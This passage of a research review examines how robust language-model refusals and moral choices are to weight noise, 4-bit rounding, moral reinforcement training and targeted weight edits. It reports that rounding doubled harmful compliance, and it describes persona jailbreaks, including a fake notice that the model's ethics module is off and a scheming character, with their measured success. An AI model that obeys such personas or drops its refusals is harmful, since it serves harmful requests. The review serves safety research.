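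Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding, which suggests that the basin shape is not unique to safety. Peng and colleagues thought it was, because scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually as noise increased. The scoring method may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues also saw smooth curves when they scored answers using probabilities. Their basins grew with model size, and the smallest model they tested, with half a billion parameters, had a smooth curve instead of a clear basin. The basin for refusal was as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

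### Rising compliance in Llama-3

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a less reassuring conclusion in *Aligned but Fragile*. They disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it about 300 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench. Llama Guard 3 and a classifier built for HarmBench judged whether each reply was harmful. A third measure counted replies that did not begin with a stock refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests that each method counted as successful, along with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

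| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
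| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

Activations are the signals inside the model as it runs. Each activation noise percentage is the noise's standard deviation divided by that of the signals it disturbs.

Every disturbance raised harmful compliance on all three measures. The smallest increases are weak evidence. At noise level 1, the HarmBench classifier flagged 4 percentage points more replies, about 12 of 300. The effect of rounding is much clearer, since storing the weights in four bits roughly doubled harmful compliance while hardly affecting perplexity. Level 2 weight noise increased perplexity far more but raised compliance less, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. Someone who checked only that a rounded model still predicted text well could therefore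 miss a large change in its refusals.

The same disturbances had different effects on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Rounding its weights to four bits did no visible harm, with the HarmBench classifier's rate going from 29.7% to 27.7%. Level 2 weight noise lowered the HarmBench classifier's rate to 24.9% but raised Llama Guard's from 30.7% to 39.0%.

When Liu and colleagues also rounded Qwen2's activations to four bits, perplexity rose from 7.6 to more than 3,200, so the model could barely produce language. The HarmBench classifier then counted 0% of replies as harmful, while the search for stock refusals counted 100% as failures, because gibberish contains neither useful instructions for a crime nor a refusal. Peng and colleagues' phrase search made the opposite error. A version of Llama-2 without safety training repeated the safety instructions in its system prompt, and the search counted the repetition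 as refusal.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both teams tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but on requests of very different difficulty. Peng and colleagues used Llama-2's system prompt, which stresses safety, and the undisturbed model failed to refuse only 0.38% of AdvBench's 520 requests. Liu and colleagues, using a similar search for refusal phrases, recorded 13.3% on HarmBench. HarmBench probably includes many more requests that the model only narrowly refuses, and the margin account predicts that noise will flip those refusals first.

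We also can't tell where the noise levels used by Liu and colleagues fall on the α scale that Peng and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues describe their weight noise as absolute and number its levels 1, 1.5 and 2, but they give no unit. It can't be the ordinary unit of the weights, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp weights of a few hundredths, whereas level 1 raised perplexity only from 8.3 to 10.4.

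Whether a model stays inside a basin also depends on the threshold used to define the basin. All three levels of weight noise leave Llama-3 inside if we allow 20% harmful compliance on the HarmBench classifier, but take it outside if we allow only 12%. A gradual rise might also look like a cliff on a coarse plot. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps along each axis. If those steps ran from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, neighbouring models differed by about 5% of the length of the weights.

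The two sets of results are compatible because a model under noise can keep refusing blatant requests while it gradually refuses fewer of the less clear-cut ones. Running both sets of requests on the same noisy copies of the model, with the noise scaled to each layer, would test this directly.

### Training for flatness

Ordinary training lowers the loss at one setting of the weights. If the loss rises steeply around that setting, a small change to the weights can undo part of the training. Several methods therefore try to lower the loss at neighbouring settings too.

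Liu and colleagues use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates how to change the weights by trying out random disturbances. It picks a random direction v, computes the loss f a short distance β along it and the same distance the other way, and forms the estimate

((f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / 2β) × v

The method then moves the weights a small step against this estimate. Averaged over many directions, these steps minimise the mean loss in a neighbourhood rather than the loss at a single point. Liu and colleagues define a "robustness gap" as the average loss under noise minus the loss without it. They prove that a small enough zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap where the ordinary gradient is zero but the gradient of the averaged loss is not.

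Most of the improvement came from more ordinary safety training. After 100 steps, the HarmBench classifier's rate under level 2 weight noise fell from 16.7% to 12.0%. Ten zeroth-order steps applied to the whole model left the rate at 12.0%. Perplexity under the same noise went from 21.7101 to 21.7099, which suggests that the weights had hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues then disturbed the layers one at a time and applied the zeroth-order steps only to the four layers where this weakened safety most. This lowered the rate to 10.7%, but the share of replies without a stock refusal rose from 14.7% to 15.6%.

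The results for rounding are mixed. With weights rounded to four bits, applying the ten zeroth-order steps to the whole model cut the HarmBench classifier's rate from 9.0% to 6.7%. Liu and colleagues also applied the steps to layers chosen by two standard methods for finding important weights. Before rounding, the two models both had a rate of 7.0% and almost identical perplexity. After rounding, their rates were 11.3% and 13.7%, worse than the 9.0% with no zeroth-order steps. A tiny change in a weight can make it round to a different value, so these differences may reflect which way particular weights happened to round as much as any change in flatness.

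Selective geometry control, the method of Yang, Tao and colleagues, targets the worst nearby disturbance instead of the average one. It builds on their finding that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the worst-case rise in the safety-training loss, and it protects only the top 1%. The method first computes the gradient of the loss for the selected weights and moves them a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes a second gradient at this worse position and uses it to update the original weights. To second order, the worst loss within distance ρ is about

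L + ρ‖∇L‖ + ½ρ²λ

where L is the current loss, ∇L is its gradient and λ is the largest curvature, all for the selected weights. Training on the worst case therefore discourages both steep slopes and sharp curvature. Yang and colleagues estimate that the weights can move at most about √(2(τ − L)/λ) before the loss reaches a danger level τ. Cutting λ to a quarter would double that distance.

The method reportedly made models safer than standard preference training did, both on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request and when some training labels were deliberately flipped. These experiments did not disturb the weights, so the claim that the method lets weights change more before a model becomes unsafe is still a theoretical prediction. Chen and colleagues did train models to withstand Gaussian weight noise, and found that the models lost less of their earlier skills during later fine-tuning.

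### From refusals to moral verdicts

None of these noise and rounding experiments measured moral verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence about moral choice. Developers train chat models heavily to refuse blatantly harmful requests, so the margins on those requests are probably large. The margin may be much smaller for a dilemma that sets a promise against a greater benefit. If so, a wide basin on AdvBench would overstate how well answers to dilemmas survive noise. Verdicts on clear-cut cases, such as gratuitous cruelty, might be as stable as refusals.

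Experiments with altered prompts give some support to this distinction. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, surface edits to descriptions of everyday conflicts had little effect on the model's verdicts. Changing the point of view or the order of verdict and explanation did shift whom the model blamed, mainly in borderline cases. Weight noise might change verdicts in the same cases, though it may not affect a model in the same way as a reworded prompt.

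*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures moral judgements on the ETHICS benchmark while adding or subtracting a "consequentialist" or an "emotional" vector at different strengths. Unlike noise, this intervention is aimed at moral behaviour. Subtracting the emotional vector at strength 5 lowered accuracy on commonsense morality from 70.8% to 58.6%. Accuracy was 49.7% on the deontology questions and 50.1% on the justice questions at every strength of either vector.

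Those two flat lines are weak evidence of robustness, because both scores are at chance and don't change by even a tenth of a percentage point. The model may simply have been giving nearly every question the same answer.

### Noise in the internal signals

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used explicitly moral material but measured models' internal activations rather than their answers. The experiments used three OLMo base models, which had received no instruction training. For each of six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations at every layer to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar form. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on 8 more.

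Reblitz-Richardson then added Gaussian noise to the stored activations of the test sentences, at standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The "critical noise" is the lowest of these levels at which the probe's accuracy, averaged over ten random draws, falls below 60% (guessing would give 50%). If accuracy never falls that low, the critical noise is set to 10.

Averaged over layers and themes, the critical noise was 5.0 for OLMo-2 1B and 2.2 for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. OLMoE's activations are much smaller, and noise of a given size obscures a small signal more easily than a large one, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show that OLMoE holds moral information less securely. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of the activations in each layer, the averages became 10.0 and 8.2, and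 the gap shrank from a factor of 2.3 to 1.2.

A second apparent difference also mostly disappeared after scaling. In raw units, probes for a single moral theme had an average critical noise of 5.0, and those for specific kinds of dilemma had 3.6, which suggested that models encoded dilemmas less robustly. After scaling, the figures were 10.0 and 9.3. Within each model, no moral theme was reliably more robust than another.

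The scaled figures are capped at 10, the highest noise level tested. A probe scores 10 whether it first fails at that level or never fails, so an average of 10.0 means only that no probe failed at a lower level. Stronger noise might still have revealed a difference. Scaling therefore shows that the raw gaps are poor evidence of a difference in robustness, but not that the signals are equally robust.

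Reblitz-Richardson also reports that OLMo-2 7B is more robust than the 1B version, with an average critical noise of 10.6 against 5.0. Part of that gap could come from the size of the activations, because the figures are in raw units. The range of noise tested could also contribute, because the 7B model faced levels up to 100, which allowed it to score above 10.

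## Different moral training from the same starting weights

Unlike noise and rounding, training with a moral reward changes the weights to favour particular moral choices. Developers can reward two copies of the same model for opposite choices, then measure how much the copies differ in behaviour and in weights. Researchers have measured the behaviour much more often than the weights.

### One game, three rewards

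In work first released in 2024, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) reports that they trained LoRA adapters with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that their rewards drew on utilitarian and deontological ethics as well as the game's payoffs.

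To see how such rewards disagree, suppose that two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. We can then write three rewards for a single move:

- Selfish: the agent's own points.
- Deontological: −3 if the agent defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
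- Utilitarian: the agent's points plus the other player's points.

Now take a round in which the other player cooperated last time and cooperates again.

| Reward | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Utilitarian | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | +2 |

The same defection is the best move under the selfish reward and the worse one under the other two. If the other player defected last time and defects again, the two moral rewards also differ. The deontological reward is 0 for either move, since there is no cooperation to betray. The utilitarian reward is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so cooperating earns more even with someone who never cooperates.

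Developers can also add a moral reward to the game's payoff, in which case its weight matters. Singh writes the combined reward as

R = R_env + αR_action

where R_env is the payoff and R_action is the moral reward for the move. With α = 0.5 and a penalty of 3, betraying a cooperator earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating. With a penalty of 1, betrayal earns 3.5 and remains the better move.

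Training on a selfish reward does not necessarily produce defection either. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, an agent that always defects gets 13 points (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while an agent that always cooperates gets 30. Whether selfish training produces a defector therefore depends on how much the training counts a move's later consequences when rewarding it.

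Tennant and colleagues used their moral rewards to train cooperative agents. They also used a moral reward to make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy.

The two GPT-4o agents mentioned earlier, one rational and one moral, were trained on supervised examples instead. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes generating these examples from economic theory and reports that small datasets were enough to shift the model towards each type of agent. The moral agent weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if both players made the same move. If the second payoff has weight κ and the first has weight 1 − κ, defecting against a cooperator in the game above is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent should cooperate if κ is above 1/3. Raising κ from 0.32 to 0.35 would therefore reverse every label in the training data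 for this situation.

### Why the agents separate

Let m now be the logit margin of cooperating over defecting, and let p be the resulting probability of cooperating. If the two moves earn r_C and r_D, the expected reward is p·r_C + (1 − p)·r_D. Differentiating this gives the basic training step

Δθ = η p(1 − p)(r_C − r_D) ∇m

where η is the learning rate. A model that starts at p = 0.5 moves by −0.25η∇m under the selfish reward in the table, by +0.75η∇m under the deontological reward and by +0.5η∇m under the utilitarian one.

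All three steps lie on the same line in weight space, with the selfish step pointing the opposite way from the other two. That line follows the gradient of the margin, so opposite rewards can produce opposite choices while the weights are still close together. In practice, the training paths soon stop being symmetric, because PPO modifies the step and agents that play differently face different situations in later rounds.

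The factor p(1 − p) also affects unlearning. It is 0.25 for an undecided agent (p = 0.5), but about 0.01 for a selfish agent that cooperates only 1% of the time. With the same rewards and gradient, the first moral training steps are therefore about 25 times smaller for the selfish agent.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

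Nearly every matrix changed, and in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the average rank of the changes was more than 99% of the maximum. A change can be sparse and still have a high rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4096 × 4096 matrix alters 0.02% of its weights but acts in 4096 independent directions. A LoRA adapter typically changes nearly every entry, but in only a few directions.

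Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. More than 90% of the final weights matched those of the original runs, the rest differed by less than 0.0001, and test scores were as good or better.

The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised training on correct answers the model had produced itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged. A preference-training method that usually changes few weights altered more than 92% of them when the data were unlike the model's own output. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs less adjustment when it is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability.

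Later work disputes both the figures and their explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. But in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers store most of these models, smaller permitted values are closer together. A weight near 0.001 can move to the next value, about 0.000008 away, and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged in one model trained with PPO falls from 81% to 52%.

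In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as changed if its stored value differed at all. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised training. By this measure, reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised training, but in some models it changes most of them.

Training may have been updating even the weights that appear unchanged, in steps too small to register. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients are dense, and that bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. Common optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, which is typically 0.000003 in reinforcement learning. The weight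 would therefore need about 26 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. These steps can accumulate because training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights.

Two other findings support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) traces the sparsity to the conversion from 32 bits to a coarser format, across five reinforcement-learning set-ups. The sparsity is weak at 32 bits and strongest at eight. But rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that training must also keep making its larger changes in the same parts of the model, or the small steps elsewhere would eventually add up to visible ones.

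These percentages don't measure distance, because a large change to 5% of the weights could move the model further than a small change to all of them. The learning rate in Mukherjee and colleagues' own runs, 0.0000005, gives a rough upper limit on the distance. A thousand steps at that rate, all in the same direction, would move a weight by about 0.0005, which is 2.5% of a weight of 0.02. Steps that partly cancel would move it less. This limit doesn't apply to LoRA, where each step changes the matrices A and B rather than the original matrix.

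The direction of the weight change also differs between training methods. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids a weight matrix's leading singular directions and hardly changes its singular values, while supervised training rotates those directions more and distorts the singular values. But Borodin and colleagues found almost no change in the singular values of OLMo 2 models after further training on instructions and other text, so the difference may depend on the model and training settings.

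Separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar excess over chance across five runs with different data and algorithms. A morally trained copy and a selfishly trained copy might therefore also change many of the same weights. But this kind of overlap doesn't measure whether a weight went up or down, so it could be high even if the two copies make opposite choices.

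It is plausible that a morally trained agent and a selfishly trained one have nearly identical weights, but nobody appears to have published a comparison. The results on sparsity don't settle the question, because they come from full fine-tuning, mostly on mathematics, code and general preferences, whereas Tennant et al. and Singh trained LoRA adapters on a game.

### Moral training under persona pressure

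Singh tested whether moral training holds up when a prompt tells the model to abandon its morals. Singh used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each original model with three LoRA versions that played the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. The selfish version received only the game's payoff. The second also received the action-based moral reward of Tennant and colleagues. The third was instead rewarded for the moral quality of its written reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4.

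Singh then placed one of five personas before the model's instructions:

- a pragmatist who thinks moral rules cause suffering
- an eminent economist who has "proved" that ethics is a bias
- Lord Varys, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*
- a fake system notice saying that the model's ethics module is switched off
- a sage who holds that the seemingly immoral choice is always the right one

The main test was a set of 30 short stories on topics such as whistleblowing and rationing scarce medicine. Each story offered four actions, which the research group had rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The score is the average rating of the chosen actions, so a lower score is more ethical.

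Without a persona, the four versions of Gemma-2-27B scored between 0.032 and 0.048, so they behaved almost equally well. Under the personas, the average score rose by 0.162 in the untrained model and by 0.153 in the selfish one, but by only 0.032 and 0.031 in the two morally trained versions. Most of the difference would not have shown up in tests without personas. These results fit the margin account if moral training mainly strengthened preferences that the model already had, but the scores can't confirm that because they record only which action the model chose.

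The results for the smaller models were less clear. Morally trained versions of Gemma-2-9B resisted four personas, but the Lord Varys persona affected them as much as it affected the model without moral training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were too small to establish with only 30 stories.

### The random-reward control

Any further training might make a model less responsive to personas, whatever the reward. To test this, Singh trained more versions of Gemma-2-27B and evaluated them on 205 stories with five random seeds. During training, a persona appeared in a quarter of the episodes, except in one control. Two control versions received a random reward between 0 and 4, the same range as the reasoning scores.

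| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise under personas | ETHICS accuracy without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 78.0% |
| Random reward, no personas | 0.058 | 0.177 | 78.0% |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.062 | 0.168 | 78.1% |
| Action reward, with personas | 0.041 | 0.045 | 67.2% |
| Reasoning reward, with personas | 0.045 | 0.030 | 67.9% |

The random rewards gave no measurable protection, so neither exposure to personas nor the training procedure can explain the effect by itself. It is less clear which part of the reasoning reward mattered, because the model may have learned the judge's preferences in argument as well as moral content. Singh had no control in which a judge rewarded something consistent but non-moral. No control in this comparison combined exposure to personas with a reward based only on the game's payoff.

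Unlike an equal-norm random control, Singh's random-reward control matched only the range and frequency of the rewards, not the size of the resulting weight changes. Random rewards reinforce a behaviour on one occasion and discourage it on the next, so the weights of the models trained on them may have changed less. The experiment shows that a consistent reward was needed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weight change's direction from that of its size.

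Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so the moral part of the action reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 responses. Yet the rise under personas fell from 0.175 to 0.045. Singh suggests that rare but consistent signals may steer training even when the training curves look flat. However, the random control is a poor match for such a sparse reward, so some other property of sparse rewards could be responsible for the drop.

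The Lord Varys persona remained the most effective of the five, raising the score to 0.280 in the untrained model and 0.167 in the version trained on reasoning. With a generic fictional persona, of a kind included in training, the trained version scored 0.048. Cersei, another *Game of Thrones* character whom Singh had kept out of training, raised its score to 0.151, compared with 0.322 in the untrained model. Training therefore gave the model some resistance to new characters, but much less than to the familiar kind of role-play.

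### The cost in ETHICS accuracy

Moral training on a two-move game made Gemma-2-27B worse at matching human labels on ETHICS. Singh tested the model on 200 yes-or-no questions about common-sense morality and duty, which have nothing to do with the game. In the first experiment, accuracy without a persona fell from 78.0% to 66.5% under both moral rewards, so at least 23 verdicts must have changed in each case. The answers remained readable, which rules out a formatting fault.

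The personas had little effect on ETHICS accuracy. Even with the Lord Varys persona, the untrained model scored 69.5%, compared with about 62% for the morally trained versions. Moral training therefore made the model more robust on the stories but less accurate on ETHICS.

Without personas, the smaller models did not show this loss. Accuracy rose from 81.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 83.0% and 83.5% for its morally trained versions, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 63%. With some personas, however, the morally trained Gemma versions gave mostly unreadable answers, so their accuracy of 50% to 60% in those cases is a poor measure of their moral judgement.

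### What changed inside the model

Singh compared the internal signals of the 27B versions using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X and Y hold the activations of two models at one layer, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

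The centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the untrained model and the two morally trained versions was 0.82 and 0.83, averaged over all 46 layers on 1,230 prompts. For a version trained on random rewards, it was 0.98. CKA compares activations rather than weights, so two models with very similar weights can have a low CKA if the small difference between their weights lies in directions that the prompts strongly excite.

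A single direction in the residual stream reproduced much of the training's effect. Singh computed it by subtracting the untrained model's average activation at layer 21 from that of the version trained on reasoning, using only prompts with a persona. Adding a large multiple of this direction to the untrained model's activations cut the average rise under personas from 0.173 to 0.054. Full training cut it to 0.030, so the direction achieved 83% of full training's improvement. ETHICS accuracy fell only to 74.5%, which suggests that most of the accuracy loss isn't necessary for resisting personas.

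Singh chose the layer and strength after looking at the data, but also tested other settings. At half the strength, the same procedure failed at four other layers. At four times the strength, the model gave unreadable answers to 140 of 205 stories. The direction acts on activations rather than weights, so its success doesn't show that a rank-one weight edit, covered in the next section, would work equally well.

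The paper describes the direction as much weaker against Lord Varys, where it recovered "only 29%". That figure is the percentage fall in the raw score, from 0.280 to 0.198, whereas the 83% is a share of the reduction achieved by full training. Full training lowered the Lord Varys score to 0.167, so the comparable figure for him is roughly 73%. For the pragmatist persona, it is about 64%. Lord Varys remains the hardest persona to resist, but by this measure the direction falls further short of full training against the pragmatist.

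Singh also tested 160 attention heads by removing them one at a time from the version trained on reasoning while it played Lord Varys. Removing any one of 25 heads made the model's choices noticeably less ethical, and removing any one of 38 made them more ethical. Each head was tested on only 30 stories, so some of these effects are probably due to chance, but the results suggest that moral training left some parts of the model that move its choices towards the persona and others that move them away from it.

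### Which games transfer

Tennant and colleagues found that some strategies learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove general moral learning, and that the training rewarded only the model's move without examining its reasons. Singh's stories differ more from the training game, since they describe medicine shortages and corrupt officials rather than payoffs.

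*Pedagogical Games* (2026) trained a model on purely numerical games with no moral language. This reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive settings whose content was unrelated to the games. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, and only if the game's complexity suited the model's ability. The effects of training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer.

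In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. If one player contributes all 10, those points become 20 and each player receives 5, so the contributor loses 5 and the other three gain 5 each. Contributing helps people who may have done nothing for the player. In a two-player game, a model can do well by learning to cooperate when its partner does, but this may be of little use when there is no partner to repay.

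The result for two-player games seems to conflict with Singh's, because Singh trained on the prisoner's dilemma and saw large effects in unrelated stories. But the two experiments measured different things. Singh's clearest gains were in resistance to hostile personas, while *Pedagogical Games* counts harmful actions. Singh's reasoning reward also brought in moral language through the judge, which could explain why that version transferred, but not why the version trained on the action reward resisted personas almost as well. A direct test would be to train the same model on both kinds of game and run it on both sets of scenarios, with and without personas.

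## Small targeted changes that alter moral behaviour

Moral training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the developer doesn't choose which weights change. A researcher can instead design a weight change directly, by copying weights from one part of a network to another, subtracting one trained model's weights from another's, or confining training to a single rank-one adapter. These changes are easy to describe, which makes it easier to tell whether a new behaviour comes from the direction of the change or from its size.

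### A promise against a greater benefit

The cleanest comparison comes from the twelve workshop networks that Ji trained. In one scenario, the group has promised a workshop for two people, but a different workshop would serve five. The network recommends one of the workshops and also answers two factual questions about which one keeps the promise and which one helps more people. The factual questions are a check, because an edit that ruined a network's ability to compare numbers could look like a change of priorities.

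Each network receives the text of the two workshops, x, and a flag for the question. The flag selects one column of weights, u, and the network calculates its scores for A and B as

scores = V tanh(Wx + u + a) + c

where W and V are weight matrices and a and c are constants. Ji's edit gave the recommendation the column that belonged to the question about numbers. For any pair of workshops, the edited network's recommendation is therefore exactly the original network's answer to that question.

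The edited networks now chose the larger group in every conflict and kept perfect accuracy on cases where the promised workshop was also the larger one. Random changes of equal size, five for each network, cut that accuracy to 91.1% but produced a consistent choice of the larger group in only 0.28% of conflicts. Switching the moral choice therefore required a change in a particular direction. Factual accuracy stayed at 100% under both kinds of change because neither touched the columns for the factual questions.

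### Why the first edit did not change a priority

The edited network no longer weighs a promise against a benefit. It picks the larger group, so if it had miscounted the people in the two workshops, the mistake would have carried over into its recommendation. Ji calls this task substitution. The original test could not detect it because choosing the larger group counted as a success in every conflict.

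To expose the substitution, Ji scored the same answers against a more demanding policy. Under this policy, the group should keep its promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people, and break it if the other workshop would help at least three more.

| Network | Chose the larger group when the gap was large | Kept the promise when the gap was small |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 100.0% |
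| Copied column | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Random change of equal size | 0.6% | 96.7% |

The edited networks even broke a promise to four people in order to help five. Ji devised this policy after seeing the results, so the table shows what the edit did but is not a fair test of how well an edit could meet the policy.

A second experiment aimed at the policy from the start. A small transformer reads the descriptions and works out how many people each workshop would help and whether the group has made no promise, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. A separate formula then gives each workshop a score:

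score = number of people helped + commitment weight

The fitted commitment weights were 0 for no promise, about 12.04 for an ordinary promise and about 24.07 for a formal pledge. The two groups in each test case differed by at most six people, so a promise should always outweigh the difference. Ji lowered the weight of an ordinary promise to 2.5 and that of a formal pledge to 4.5. The larger group should then outweigh a promise when the difference is at least three people, and a pledge when it is at least five.

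| Change | Ordinary promise: kept at gaps 1–2 | Ordinary promise: broken at gaps 3–6 | Formal pledge: kept at gaps 1–4 | Formal pledge: broken at gaps 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Random change of equal size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |
| Factual answer substituted | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Promise and pledge weights lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
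| Promise weight alone lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Editing both weights and substituting the factual answer give identical scores at large gaps. Their scores differ at small gaps because editing the weights preserved a trade-off that substituting the answer removed. Neither method reached 100% on formal pledges because the transformer sometimes treated a room number as the number of people helped.

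Random changes did considerable damage this time because they act on only two weights, and a random direction in two dimensions often points partly the same way as the edit. The typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.71 for two weights and 0.14 for the 48 weights of the earlier experiment. The edit of both weights has a length of √(9.54² + 19.57²), or about 21.8. To break an ordinary promise at gaps of three to six, a random change of that length has to lower the promise weight by between 6 and 9, and roughly 36% to 41% of directions do so. An equal-norm random control is therefore a demanding comparison only when the edit could have pointed in many directions.

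### Moving between two trained networks

In an earlier pilot, Ji started from a single trained network with 322 parameters and made two copies. Both received the same further training examples, except that the labels on conflicts favoured the promise for one copy and the larger group for the other. With θ_C and θ_B as the resulting weights, Ji tested networks at

θ_C + α(θ_B − θ_C)

for values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is simply the second copy, so its choice of the larger group is guaranteed. The intermediate points are more informative. Halfway along, the network chose the larger group in 60% of conflict presentations, and three-quarters of the way along it did so in 97.5%. Random moves of the same lengths gave 0% and 2.0%.

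A follow-up used more varied numbers of people and added a third direction, a single step along the gradient that favours the larger group. The sizes in the table are percentages of the length of the original network's weights.

| Size of change | Direction | Chose the larger group in both orders | Correctly identified the larger group | Correct when promise and benefit agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
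| 10% | Towards the other copy | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | Gradient | 18.8% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| 10% | Random | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 20% | Towards the other copy | 25.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20% | Gradient | 97.9% | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| 20% | Random | 0.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 40% | Towards the other copy | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 40% | Gradient | 100.0% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| 40% | Random | 0.0% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

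Random changes of 40% made the networks worse at comparing numbers but never produced a consistent switch. Someone who tested only random changes would have concluded that the promise-keeping was very robust. A 20% change towards the other copy switched the choice in every conflict with a gap of four and in none with a smaller gap. That fits the margin account if the preference for the promise was weakest where breaking it would help the most people. Changes along the gradient switched choices at smaller sizes, but they also made the networks worse at identifying the larger group.

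These changes are not tiny, since a perpendicular change of 20% gives a cosine similarity of about 0.98 and one of 40% gives about 0.93. The networks are also very small and synthetic, and in the two column and commitment-weight experiments the editor could see what each edited weight was for. Ji has proposed a blind test in which a separate editor must find a suitable change in a small language model that reads full prompts. Three attempts to train such models fell short of the required accuracy, so the test has not yet taken place.

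### Weight arithmetic

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies a similar subtraction to language models. The method begins with a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait, and then under one that asks for its opposite. They fine-tune two copies of the model with LoRA, one on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies, the direction for the trait is

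w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

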